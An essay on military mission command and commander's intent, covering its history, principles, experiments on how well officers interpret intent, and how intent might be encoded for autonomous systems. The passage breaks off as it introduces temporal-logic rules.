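# Mission command and commander's intent in autonomous military systems

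## What mission command asks of a subordinate

In mission command, a commander states what a unit must achieve and why, and the subordinate who leads the unit decides how. The main tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan fails. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) notes that the armed forces of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all profess the doctrine. NATO has also made it the alliance's command philosophy. Its developers had human officers in mind, but armed forces now also use vehicles, aircraft and software that act with little human direction. Hepworth and colleagues doubt that every principle of the doctrine carries over to these systems.

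The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines mission command as the Army's way of directing its forces that lets subordinates make decisions and leaves execution to them as far as the situation allows. The case for it starts with the disorder of combat, where the enemy acts unexpectedly, roads turn out to be impassable, and units use up their supplies. No single commander has the knowledge or time to make every decision that follows, and the officer on the spot often understands the change better than headquarters does.

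The opposite method is the detailed order, *Befehlstaktik* in German. According to the glossary of an opinion article in The Forge, an Australian defence website, such an order fixes the means, places, routes and times in advance, and a subordinate who finds that it no longer fits must report back and wait for a new one. Armies mix the two methods. The U.S. Army keeps tighter control where many units must act in close sequence, as in an air assault or a river crossing, and gives subordinates far more freedom in a pursuit. The Australian Army also uses a spectrum, and a diagram reproduced by the Australian Army Research Centre places detailed command and guided command at the two ends of mission command itself.

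### From the Prussian army to NATO

POGO's *Mission Command with Bruce Gudmundsson and Don Vandergriff* (2019) traces the doctrine to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 gives the same origin but misdates Jena to 1809. Prussian officers spent decades arguing over how to command large, widely spread armies. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that no plan could be relied on past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He thought a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work and ends up with more than he can do. The Prussians used the method in their wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

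The German name for mission command is *Auftragstaktik*, which English writers usually render as "mission-type tactics". The Australian Army Research Centre prefers to call it a leadership method, because *Auftrag* covers both purpose and objective and the idea was never confined to tactics. NDU Press (2020) cautions against a popular American reading that attributes Prussian success simply to pushing decisions as far down as possible. Decentralisation helped make the method work, but by the U.S. Army's own account it also needed a common approach to operations and subordinates trained to decide for themselves.

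The U.S. Army's 1905 field regulations already included a similar idea, that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) describes how, after the Second World War, generals such as William DePuy and Donn Starry looked to the way outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front. Australia adopted the doctrine in the 1990s through American and British advocates, according to The Forge. The U.S. Army made it official in May 2012. Finney and Klug (2016), in *Mission Command in the 21st Century*, attribute that move to a decade in Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep pace with events.

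Writing mission command into doctrine did not settle how armies practiced it. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) reported that the U.S. Army had used the term for a philosophy, a staff function and a system, and that it revised the manual in 2019 partly to undo the confusion. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The doctrine described below is therefore what Western armies ask of subordinates, not always what subordinates do.

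### The seven principles

The Army listed six principles of mission command in 2012 and seven in the 2019 edition of its doctrine: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In March 2025, War on the Rocks gave the same seven as the Army's definition.

Competence is the addition to the list, and it comes first because it determines how much freedom a commander can give. Commanders continually assess their subordinates' skill and delegate accordingly. Trust must be mutual. A lieutenant will act without orders only if she expects her captain to support her when a reasonable decision turns out badly, and the captain will let her act that way only after seeing how she makes decisions. The Army sees few shortcuts to this trust, which comes from shared training and hardship.

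Shared understanding means a common picture of the situation, the problem and the operation's purpose. Much of it comes from schooling, because officers who have learned the same doctrine and vocabulary need fewer words to understand each other. The rest comes from discussion, in which the Army wants juniors to be able to contradict their seniors without fear of reproach. Two officers with a shared understanding may still choose different solutions, but they need to agree on the outcome.

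A mission order is a way of writing an order rather than a separate type of document. The commander states the situation, the intent, each unit's task and its purpose, and the minimum of coordinating instructions, but does not specify the method. The commander also omits anything the unit already does by standing procedure, which is partly why mission orders are short.

Disciplined initiative is the duty to depart from the plan when events require it, within the commander's intent and the law. It is disciplined because subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. They must then act, and report when they can. The Army's 1941 field manual warned that inaction would bring harsher censure than an error of judgment. The example the Army now uses is the landing in Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers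 far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever Axis positions they came across, cut communications lines and set up roadblocks, and the most exaggerated German reports put their strength at ten times the real figure. The Army credits the account to a popular military website and chose it as a success, so it illustrates the principle but does not show how often such improvisation works.

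Risk acceptance, the last of the seven principles of mission command, requires the subordinate to act on incomplete information and the commander to allow it. The Army distinguishes this from gambling, which it defines as staking the force without a reasonable level of information about the likely outcome.

### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The U.S. Army lets commanders choose the format of an intent statement but names three things it may contain. The purpose explains why the unit is conducting the operation and how the operation serves the next commander up. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do to reach the end state, such as holding a piece of ground, whichever unit does them. The end state is the condition the commander wants friendly forces, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population to be in when the operation is over. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian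 doctrine as listing "purpose, method and end state" instead.

Commanders write their intent statement themselves and, where possible, deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask questions. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the order in front of them. Each commander's intent must also fit within that of the commander two levels up.

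ADP 6-0 reproduces a good early example. In April 1864 General Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to move against Johnston's army, break it up, and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior, damaging its war resources. Grant offered no plan of campaign, writing that he wished to "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he did ask to see Sherman's plan. Sherman replied by restating the aim in his own words and adding an implication of it, that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. The exchange let Grant check, before anyone marched, that Sherman had understood him.

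In *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, Downes (1993), a Marine Corps reserve captain, argued that supporting the commander's intent, rather than accomplishing the mission, should be the most important objective on the battlefield. A task is the commander's best estimate, made before the fighting, of what will achieve the purpose behind it. Suppose a commander wants to force an enemy to move in a certain direction and picks one of several ways to do it. If that way becomes impossible, subordinates who know only the task won't know what to do next, but those who also know what he wanted the enemy to do can work out another way.

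Much of his article complains about commanders' habits, which he wanted to change. He thought many commanders settled on a scheme of manoeuvre first and then wrote an intent to fit it, which gives a subordinate nothing to fall back on when the scheme fails. He also conceded that an intent can go out of date, though it lasts longer than the tasks beneath it.

Lieutenant General Robert Brown's foreword to Finney and Klug's anthology includes a diagram that shows the commander's intent as an area and the commander's preferred solution as one point in it. A subordinate's solution will usually be a different point in that area, and the distance between the two represents the risk that the commander takes on. A solution outside the area calls for correction. Under this model, a commander who insists on his own solution has stopped using mission command.

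### Where initiative stops

The edge of that area is the first limit on a subordinate. The Army expects anyone considering a departure from the plan to judge whether the action will further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If time permits, the subordinate reports the new situation, recommends a course of action and lets the commander adjust what other units are doing. If he cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, he must act. If he is unsure whether to contact the commander first or act, the Army wants him to act, provided he can stay within the intent. James Dubik, a retired general whom Brown quotes, says more bluntly that units must be able to act "not only in the absence of orders but also contrary to orders".

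The law is a different kind of limit, because a commander's intent cannot override it. Commanders and subordinates must comply with domestic and international law, including the law of war, and with the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom force may be used. The duty to obey extends only to lawful orders, so a soldier who is ordered to shoot prisoners must refuse. This refusal goes against what the commander wants, whereas an officer who abandons a failed plan is still trying to achieve it.

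Under American doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but never responsibility, and the subordinate remains accountable to the commander for how he uses that authority. Both must explain their decisions and can be punished for them.

How much room the law leaves for initiative is disputed. An article in The Forge argues that Australia borrowed the German method but kept a plain legal duty to follow lawful orders, with no leeway to vary or ignore one that no longer fits, and that few Australians truly practise the method as a result. Hepworth and colleagues report that Australian doctrine describes disciplined initiative as a duty. If the article is right about the law, an Australian officer can have a doctrinal duty to depart from an order without clear legal cover for doing so. The article is one writer's opinion and somewhat idealises the Germans, but its main argument, that it is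 unreasonable to hold a subordinate responsible for a task he had no right to question, reject or adjust, is hard to dismiss.

German doctrine goes furthest in combining a subordinate's freedom to choose methods with individual conscience. *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership", is the leadership philosophy of the Bundeswehr, the armed forces that West Germany founded after the war. Its ideal soldier is a citizen in uniform. The Bundestag's *The principles of Innere Führung* describes the philosophy's aim as reducing conflicts between service members' rights as citizens and their military duties to a tolerable level. Superiors must lead with respect for human dignity. The Bundestag concedes that the concept has never been precisely defined and that its meaning is still debated.

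Ethik und Militär's *What's the Matter with Innere Führung* (2016) recounts how West Germany's new army claimed the resistance against Nazism as part of its tradition and required every superior to encourage "thoughtful obedience". Leading by mission, the modern German name for *Auftragstaktik*, was part of Innere Führung from the beginning. The study *Auftragstaktik ja Innere Führung* also finds the two ideas deeply intertwined. According to The Forge, each soldier must keep reassessing whether the task is constitutional, legal and moral.

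Initiative and conscience both require a subordinate to know the purpose of an order. An officer who knows why he is to take a village can find another way of taking it, and can also notice if the reason is criminal. But initiative does not automatically bring conscience with it. German units used *Auftragstaktik* in the Second World War, and their freedom to choose methods did not stop a criminal regime from using them. The founders of the Bundeswehr added the duty of conscience because they had seen *Auftragstaktik* work without it.

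### The bridge, the ford and the road

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander orders one of her companies, about a hundred soldiers under a captain, to seize a bridge by 06:00 so that the brigade can cross the river at dawn, before enemy reserves arrive. The company reaches the river in the dark and finds the bridge destroyed. An open ford lies 3 km to the east, but it is outside the company's boundary, the line on the map that separates its area from a neighbouring unit's, and there are civilians on the road to it.

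Under a detailed order, the captain would report the bridge down and wait. Under a mission order, he could still fail by following it too literally, occupying the ruins by 06:00 and reporting the task complete. A good captain sees that taking the bridge no longer serves its purpose. The brigade commander wanted a crossing ahead of the reserves, and the ford is useful only if it gives her one.

Whether it does is hard to judge. A ford that soldiers can wade may stop heavy vehicles, so he has to assess the depth, the riverbed, the banks and how many vehicles could cross in an hour. He has to ask why the enemy blew up the bridge and left the ford alone. He also has to guess how far away the reserves are. The 06:00 deadline was set for the bridge, and depending on that distance, a crossing at 07:30 might be just as good or useless.

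The captain also has to consider the rest of the brigade, whose engineers, artillery and traffic plan are all set up for a crossing at the bridge. A river crossing is one of the operations the Army wants to control most tightly, so he has a strong reason to call the brigade commander before doing anything else. He tells her what he has found, what he recommends and what he will do unless she forbids it. While he waits for an answer, he sends a few soldiers towards the ford, as far as his boundary. If the radio is dead and little of the night is left, he has to decide alone whether holding the ford will help her more than having his company where she expects it.

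The boundary is meant to keep units from getting in each other's way or shooting at each other. The Forge describes German practice as combining an eagerness to help neighbours with a firm rule against interfering in other people's business, and here the two conflict. The captain first calls the neighbouring unit, which may know the ford, may be closer to it, or may be about to shell it. If nobody answers, American doctrine tends to favour action. Experienced officers could still disagree about whether it favours action strongly enough to justify sending a company into another unit's area at night.

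The order did not cover the civilians at all. The captain may not attack them, however urgent the mission, but he has more to think about than avoiding a crime. If they are refugees, a brigade's worth of vehicles on the same road could crush them, block their escape or draw enemy fire onto them. He might send soldiers ahead to guide them off the road, take a slower route across country, or advise the brigade commander that the ford will take longer than it appears to on the map. The Army wants higher commanders to identify and reduce ethical risks so that their juniors do not have to carry them, but this risk appeared only after the order was written, and the captain is the one facing it. What he does will depend partly on knowing what his commander would tolerate, which he may have learned from serving under her rather than from anything she wrote.

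Finally, he has to decide whether to leave some soldiers at the bridge or take them all, and what would make him turn back. He will have to explain these decisions afterwards.

### When the company is a set of machines

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. The term includes unarmed systems, such as a supply vehicle that picks its own route. Autonomous weapons have no universally accepted definition, but Hepworth and colleagues identify the U.S. Defense Department's as the most commonly cited. It describes a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". They also treat autonomy as a matter of degree. An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, connected to tools so that it can plan and act towards a goal. A system's configuration is the set of objectives, priorities,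 limits, thresholds and written instructions that govern its behaviour on a mission.

Military writers mostly imagine autonomous systems working beside people. A War on the Rocks article opens with an infantry company in 2028 whose platoons include autonomous ground vehicles with mortars and attack drones. Algorithms suggest where to place the company's fires, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions and give the orders. *From the Editor in Chief* (Parameters, 2026) argues for fitting AI into human-machine teams in a way that preserves human judgment. In both cases, a captain or lieutenant is still there to notice refugees.

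Suppose instead that the brigade commander sends only uncrewed ground vehicles and drones to the river, with an AI agent planning their movements under a configuration written before the mission. They find the same ruined bridge, the same ford and the same people on the road. They will do something next, even if they only stop. The system might work out that the bridge no longer matters. Whoever wrote the configuration might have settled the boundaries in advance, without knowing about the ford. Perhaps nobody weighs the danger to the civilians. Which of the captain's judgments remain when machines replace the company, and whose are they?

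## How well people interpret a commander's intent

The captain at the ruined bridge had to work out what his commander would want in a situation the commander had not foreseen. Since the 1990s, researchers have run a few experiments to test how often real officers get this right.

Misunderstandings of a commander's intent can arise at several points. The commander forms a picture of the operation and what she wants from it, and puts part of that picture into an order. Her subordinate fills in the rest from his training and his knowledge of her, and tells her what he has understood. Later, he has to apply her intent to an event that neither of them expected.

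### What goes unsaid

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, developed an influential account of what subordinates have to infer beyond the commander's words. David Bryant and two colleagues describe it in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). Explicit intent is what the commander communicates openly, in written or spoken orders and in the questions and answers that follow. Implicit intent is the unspoken expectations, values and habits that a subordinate needs to understand those words. Pigeau and McCann draw the two as a pyramid, with explicit intent as the small tip. Below it are personal expectations, which come from a person's own experience, then military ones, which come from doctrine and tradition, and at the base cultural ones, including moral values. The more explicit and implicit intent the people on an operation share, the more "common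 intent" they have.

In the bridge example, the brigade commander's explicit intent was to cross at dawn, before the enemy reserves arrived. She did not write that she would rather be woken than surprised, or how much delay she would accept to keep her vehicles away from refugees. She could have put some of this in the order, but she could not have known which of her expectations would matter that night. She may never have put some of them into words, even for herself. An order that covered everything would also be too long to remember under fire.

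People in ordinary conversation also leave out most of their meaning and trust the listener to supply it. In *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, Pigeau and McCann give an example of what happens when the listener declines to do so. In a work-to-rule, a form of industrial action, employees do only what their written duties require. This slows the business down because the rules don't cover the many small problems that workers normally solve without being asked.

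Shared expectations also save time in battle. The Marine Corps Association's *Implicit Communications* uses Admiral Nelson as its model. His captains understood him so well that after he was killed they kept following his intent and won.

The pyramid is a theory, and its proportions are a guess. Bryant and his colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the three lower layers matter in the order drawn. The layers also overlap, since armies grow out of the cultures around them. Another contributor to the same book, the defence researcher Keith Stewart, noted in 2008 that there was no validated measure of common intent, so nobody could say how much of it a force needs.

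### Passing intent down

Sometimes the commander's intent is itself unclear. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* describes competing priorities as a common failure, as when a commander tells a unit to take a hill and also not to lose any soldiers. It proposes a strict ranking, which helps with the priorities a commander has thought of but not with those she left unstated.

More is lost as orders pass down the chain of command. Colonel Bernd Horn, who also writes in Stouffer and Farley, was commanding a Canadian battalion when it was ordered to stand by after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He briefed his company commanders at length on the situation, the probable tasks and locations, and how much notice they would have. Months later he came across the orders given by one of his platoon commanders, only two levels below him. They were three lines long: no idea what is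 happening, be ready to move, could be security work anywhere.

Horn also gives a successful example, from Rwanda in August 1994. The Canadian commander of the UN force there had reports of mass killings in the southeast and very few troops. He sent one platoon, fewer than 40 soldiers, to establish a presence, reassure the population and find out whether the reports were true. The soldiers patrolled so constantly, on foot and in vehicles, that local officials believed one or two whole companies had arrived, and people began returning to their villages. Nobody had told the platoon to make itself look larger. Both stories come from an officer who wanted to promote mission command, and they show only that subordinates can understand or misunderstand a commander's intent.

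Armies try to catch misunderstandings by having subordinates brief the commander on the order they were given. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the intent soon after receiving the order. In a backbrief, they explain how they plan to carry it out. A former U.S. battalion commander, who led an 850-soldier task force in Iraq in 2007, recommends both to business readers in Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*.

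Both are useful for checking whether a subordinate has understood the plan, but they are much less useful for predicting what he will do once the plan has failed, which is when he needs the intent. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) describe the difficulty as one of context, because a subordinate often has to interpret intent later and in different circumstances from those in which the commander communicated it. They designed an experiment around that gap.

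### The Shattuck and Woods experiment

Lawrence Shattuck, who taught at West Point, and David Woods, who studied complex control systems at Ohio State University, worked with four active-duty U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion provided its commander and four company commanders, for a total of 16 subordinates. The battalion commanders knew that the subject was intent, but the company commanders knew only that they were practicing writing orders.

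Each battalion received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The battalion commander and his staff had a week to turn it into their own order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

An investigator read all the orders and wrote two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company from completing its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had succeeded more easily than anyone expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers considered the written intent sufficient to guide a response in both cases.

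Each battalion commander first explained how he would expect his company commanders to react to unexpected events. The company commanders then faced the same events and reasoned aloud on video. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched the one he had described. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers and commented on how each battalion communicated intent.

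Sixteen officers each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of these (53%) as matches. Shattuck and Woods then removed six. In three, the company commander had given the expected answer, to stay where he was, only because he had misread the information. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a decision that differed substantially from his own because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34%, which is the figure the experiment is known for.

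The recordings also showed how the officers reached their answers. Officers whose answers matched their commander's first established where friendly and enemy forces were. They also referred to the intent statement and saw that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those whose answers did not match generally never mentioned the intent. One planned a manoeuvre that could not have been finished in time. A few refused to decide without more information, and some ignored what they had been told about the enemy. Others kept to their assigned mission even though an event on an adjacent part of the battlefield endangered the whole operation.

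Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders did not seem to interpret their intent any better. Time served ranged from one week to 21 months. The study included so few officers that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### What the 34% measures

The figure measures how often a subordinate chose what his commander would have chosen, for reasons the researchers accepted, though it is often easy to misread as the share of officers who made good decisions. Stewart, who reviewed the experiment in 2008, thought the battalion commanders had apparently compared courses of action, when they could have asked whether a different course still fell within their intent. In terms of General Brown's diagram, the experiment scored how close each officer came to the commander's preferred solution.

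This matters most for the three responses that commanders accepted but the researchers excluded. If those decisions were different but within the intent, mission command was working as intended. Including them would raise the count to 14 of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 responses that commanders rejected might also have served the commanders' purpose. Shattuck and Woods argue that a good intent statement should define a range of acceptable solutions, which is hard to reconcile with how they scored the responses.

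A mismatched decision can even be the better one, because the battalion commanders' answers were the standard and nobody tested whether they were right. But several of the failures the researchers describe, such as planning a move there was no time for, were plainly mistakes by any standard.

The sample is also small. A conventional 95% interval around 11 out of 32 runs from roughly 20% to 52%, and the true uncertainty is greater because each officer answered twice and each commander judged eight responses. The experiment had no comparison group of officers who had seen no intent statement, so it could not measure how much the statements helped.

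The result is still a problem for the doctrine. These officers had plenty of time, a written intent and a backbrief, and they were not under fire. Yet even by the commanders' own generous judgment, subordinates departed from what the commanders expected in nearly half the episodes. Shattuck and Woods suggest testing understanding with hypothetical events before an operation, which would expose such differences in time to discuss them.

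### Later experiments

Stewart's review covers eight studies in all. They measure different things, so their scores cannot be compared with the 34%, but they help show where misunderstandings arise.

During an army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy gave an Australian brigade commander and his subordinates one-sentence situations and asked them to rank four possible reactions to each by how well they fitted the intent. Agreement was high in some cases. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with one another but disagreed with their commander. A group can therefore share an understanding that differs from its commander's, and how easily its members work together will not reveal the problem.

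In a much larger exercise, Andrew Leggatt tested more than 100 people in a headquarters spread across several countries. They read statements about the operation and marked each as true or false based on the commander's intent. The commander, a U.S. Marine major general, helped word the statements. Philip Farrell's analysis found that participants were right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those in the non-English-speaking countries scored lower but were just as confident, which suggests that they did not know what they had missed. The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best, mainly because they were better at spotting what he did *not* want. Stewart suspects that spotting this depends on implicit intent, since orders concentrate on what a commander does want. This is plausible, but many of those involved thought the statements did not test implicit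 intent well enough.

In a joint U.S.–Singapore experiment, teams with sophisticated, fully connected command tools understood the commander's intent less well than teams with basic tools, although the researchers had expected the opposite. A later multinational exercise compared a headquarters in one place with a distributed one. Observers rated the single-site headquarters as having the better grasp of the commander's orders at five of six points, although both headquarters improved over the three weeks.

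### How far armies practise the doctrine

All of these experiments assume that commanders leave decisions to their subordinates. Officers' accounts suggest that practice is uneven. General Townsend admitted that American soldiers had doubts, and Horn similarly says that the Canadian army praised mission command in theory for years without necessarily practising it.

Vietnam provides a vivid example of the opposite habit, close supervision from above. Pigeau and McCann quote the historian Martin van Creveld on a company commander in a firefight whose battalion commander circled above him in a helicopter, with the brigade commander above that and the division commander higher still. Senior officers supervised companies from the air because radios and helicopters had made it possible. Live data feeds now make similar supervision tempting.

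Around 2000, U.S. Army schools had officers write intent statements but also gave them almost no practice in interpreting one after a plan had failed. Jules Molloy and colleagues later built a computer-based trainer to provide this practice, which is described in Stouffer and Farley's volume. Trainees write orders based on a superior's intent, then revise them when the situation changes. They also rate their confidence that the rest of the team interpreted the intent the same way. This rating is useful because Leggatt's participants were confident even when they were wrong.

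### Is decentralisation the right place to start?

If subordinates often misjudge intent, armies could train them better or give them fewer decisions. In *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), Andrew Hill, then a professor at the U.S. Army War College, and Heath Niemi, an Army colonel, favour choosing between the two without a default. They object that the Army made mission command its whole philosophy of command, while the other services treated it as one method among several. Officers therefore start by assuming they should decentralise, and the doctrine gives them little help in deciding which level of command should have control.

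Hill and Niemi first dispute the historical case for mission command. The Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple depended on keeping formation, and independent decisions inside them would have ruined both. The armies of Gustavus Adolphus won by controlling massed musket fire more tightly. Whether central or local control works better has varied with technology and the enemy.

They also think advocates overstate the value of speed. Custer decided quickly at the Little Bighorn and was defeated, while Fabius Maximus wore down Hannibal by refusing to fight a decisive battle. Sensors and communications also now bring headquarters far more information, including about electronic and cyber activity that nobody in the field can perceive unaided, which weakens the old argument that only the officer on the spot can see what is happening.

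They think situational understanding is still scarce, by which they mean knowing why something is happening and what to do about it. Most officers are neither brilliant nor foolish, so handing decisions down will produce widely varying results. Their alternative, "flexive command", would give each decision to whoever understands it best and can still act in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Commanders would consider how quickly the decision must be made, how complex the problem is, the burden of communicating and the political consequences of failure.

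Shattuck and Woods's results support the point about variation, but they do not show that headquarters would decide better, because the experiment used the senior commander's answer as the standard. The U.S.–Singapore result is also a reason not to assume that more connections bring more understanding.

Defenders of mission command have good answers to some of these criticisms, including that the doctrine is already flexible. Horn wrote in 2008 that mission command does not suit every person or situation, and the Army's 2019 manual, published after Hill and Niemi's article, also allows tighter control. The remaining disagreement is about whether mission command should be the default.

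A stronger answer is that delegation gives subordinates practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in their guidance on mission command, treat trust and personal relationships as the basis of speed and agility. Trust and relationships take time to build. Hill and Niemi accept that subordinates must act alone when communications fail, but a commander who delegates only at that moment will be relying on people who have never practised doing so. This is a good reason to delegate more in training than any single exercise requires, but a weaker reason to delegate a decision in war when the link is working and someone else plainly understands the situation better.

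### A standard for machines

An autonomous system should be measured against officers like those in the experiments, who sometimes forgot to consult the commander's intent at all, rather than the officer described in the manuals, who shares his commander's understanding and departs from the plan only when he should. The officers in the experiments are closer to the people the system would replace or work beside.

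Shattuck and Woods's design could be adapted to compare an autonomous system with a group of officers. Researchers would give both the same order, intent and information, then present them with the same unexpected event. The commander would say in advance what response she expected. Afterwards, she would answer a broader question that Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo proposed for judging subordinates' orders: do they use the available forces to best serve my intent? Independent officers would judge whether each decision was lawful and sound, since the commander may be wrong.

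Thirty-four per cent would be a poor standard for an autonomous system, because it comes from one small exercise and because an officer who is unsure can often ask before he acts. A system might match its commander more often than those company commanders did and still make mistakes that none of them would have made, such as failing to recognise the people on the road as refugees. A comparison of systems with officers therefore has to record what each got wrong and how badly, as well as how often.

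## How intent is written into a machine

To compare a machine with a company commander, someone must first put the commander's intent into a form the machine can use. A captain receives a paragraph and a briefing and fills in the rest from his training, but software needs the order as data, goals, rules or instructions. Engineers have tried at least five overlapping ways of supplying it, and one system can combine several.

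In a 2017 article, CERDEC, then the U.S. Army's research centre for mission command technology, ranked systems by how much a person has to spell out for them. In "command by directive", an operator controls every step, as when driving a bomb-disposal robot with a joystick. In "command by plan", the operator picks waypoints on a map and the software works out how to reach them around obstacles. In "command by intent", the operator gives only the objective, and the software works out the tasks as well. CERDEC's example objective was to patrol and secure an area. By the Army's own definitions, that is a task without an intent, because it leaves out the reason for securing the area. Engineers and companies often use "intent" in this looser sense, for any order without much detail, so the orders they describe may not include a purpose.

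### Orders with fixed fields

Battle Management Language grew out of a problem in military training. Commanders wanted to practise on the command systems they would use in war, with a computer simulating the battle. The two kinds of software could not exchange orders, so an extra person had to enter each order into the simulation and the results into the command system. NATO's modelling and simulation group sponsored experiments with a shared language for orders and reports. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published a version for coalitions in 2014.

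An officer writing an order in the language specifies who, what, where, when and why. For the bridge, "who" is the company, "where" is a set of coordinates and "when" is 06:00. "What" is a term from an agreed vocabulary, such as "seize". The software checks the entries and sends them as a structured message that the receiving program can read without interpreting English.

How much detail the officer has to give depends on who receives the order. A human company can act on "seize", but for a robot that cannot plan, someone has to break the seizure down into movements that individual vehicles can carry out directly. The language therefore has to express both mission orders and very detailed ones in the same format.

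The "why" field is where a commander's purpose would go, but it holds little. For the bridge, it might contain "enable" and the reference number of the brigade's crossing. Hieb and Schade's *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* argues that a data model, which lists the permitted entries and how they relate, cannot express a commander's goals well enough. It proposes a formal grammar based on one that linguists use to describe human languages. With a grammar, a writer can combine a limited vocabulary into many different statements that a program can still take apart reliably.

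*The Operations Intent and Effects Model* applies similar thinking to mixed forces of people and robots. It treats intent as critical for automated command systems because missions are uncertain and the organisations supporting a mission can change after it begins. The standards body set out to replace the 2014 standard with C2SIM, which combines orders and reports with the data needed to set up a simulation. *C2SIM Operationalization Extended to Autonomous Systems* extends C2SIM from simulated units to autonomous ones, drawing on the work of a NATO technical group.

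These languages are good at preventing the sender and receiver from attaching different meanings to the same word, but they can't express anything their vocabulary doesn't cover. A commander can add a sentence of free text, but then the software has to interpret English again. Adding a field for purpose doesn't ensure that the software will use it. A vehicle's planner can receive "enable the brigade's crossing" and still compute its route from the coordinates and the deadline alone. Similarly, some of the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's experiment answered without mentioning the intent.

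### Plays

A sports team can carry out a complicated move when someone calls its name, because the players have practised it. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's delegation interfaces apply this idea to automation through "plays", which are named team behaviours with adjustable settings. The drone swarms in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also used plays.

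Designers and experienced operators first write a library of plays, which might include one called "secure crossing". The commander selects that play, marks the bridge on a map, and sets the start time, the number of vehicles and how far drones may scout ahead. The software then assigns a role to each vehicle and works out the routes and timings. If the commander dislikes part of the result, she can change a setting or specify that part herself.

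A play is in effect a standing procedure for machines. Plays also make the system easier to predict, since operators can rehearse them and learn how they usually unfold.

The vehicles do not receive the commander's reason for calling a play. She might secure a bridge so her brigade can cross it or to stop the enemy from crossing. The two plays could look identical until the enemy is about to retake the bridge. She would then want it intact if her brigade still had to cross, but might want it blown up if her aim was to stop the enemy. A designer can add a setting for this or write two plays, but has to anticipate the difference. The designer also decides what "secure" includes, such as whether the vehicles check the far bank, and a commander who has never read the details may assume something else.

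Armies have practical reasons to want such group commands. *MISSION COMMAND FOR AUTONOMOUS SYSTEMS (MCAS)* (2015) points out that the number of operators has been growing with the number of robots, which increases the cost. The British Army has been testing an alternative with eight uncrewed aircraft, according to Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. Two industry teams each supplied a design, and soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with the resulting test system by September 2026. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon, who works on the army's future capabilities, defines true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups".

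### Weights, limits and formulas

Plays require someone to write each behaviour beforehand. Planning software can instead generate many possible plans and choose the one that scores best without breaking any set limits. The commander or her staff specify what counts towards the score, the weight of each factor, and the limits.

Suppose the machine company can reach the ford by two routes. The road would get it there on time, but the planner expects enemy fire to destroy three vehicles. The route across country would make it 30 minutes late, with an expected loss of one vehicle. The planner adds up a cost for each route:

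cost = minutes late + *w* × vehicles lost

Here *w* is how many minutes of delay the commander would accept to save one vehicle. The road has a penalty of 3*w* and the cross-country route has a penalty of 30 + *w*, so the road has the lower penalty whenever *w* is below 15. Raising *w* from 14 to 16 therefore switches the company's route from the road to the fields.

No ordinary intent statement contains that number. A captain makes the same trade without calculating it, and might make it differently at midnight and at 05:45. The formula has the advantage of making the trade visible, so the commander can inspect it and object. But someone has to choose the number, and that choice is partly a command decision. The formula also treats every minute of delay as equally harmful. In the real operation, the first 30 minutes might do no harm, and the next five might let the enemy reserves reach the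 river.

A hard limit removes a plan whatever its score. If the configuration forbids vehicles from using a road with civilians on it, the planner discards the road route even when *w* is 1. This suits absolute prohibitions, since no amount of time saved should justify attacking civilians. Limits work less well for questions of degree. A rule against driving within 500 metres of any civilian might close every route to the river and leave the planner with no plan. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians outright, but it also requires commanders attacking a military target to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A hard limit cannot express that comparison, and a fixed weight can express it only crudely.

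Engineers can write limits and goals more precisely in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold. In its usual notation, G means "always" and F means "eventually", and a writer can attach a deadline. Three rules for the river crossing might be:

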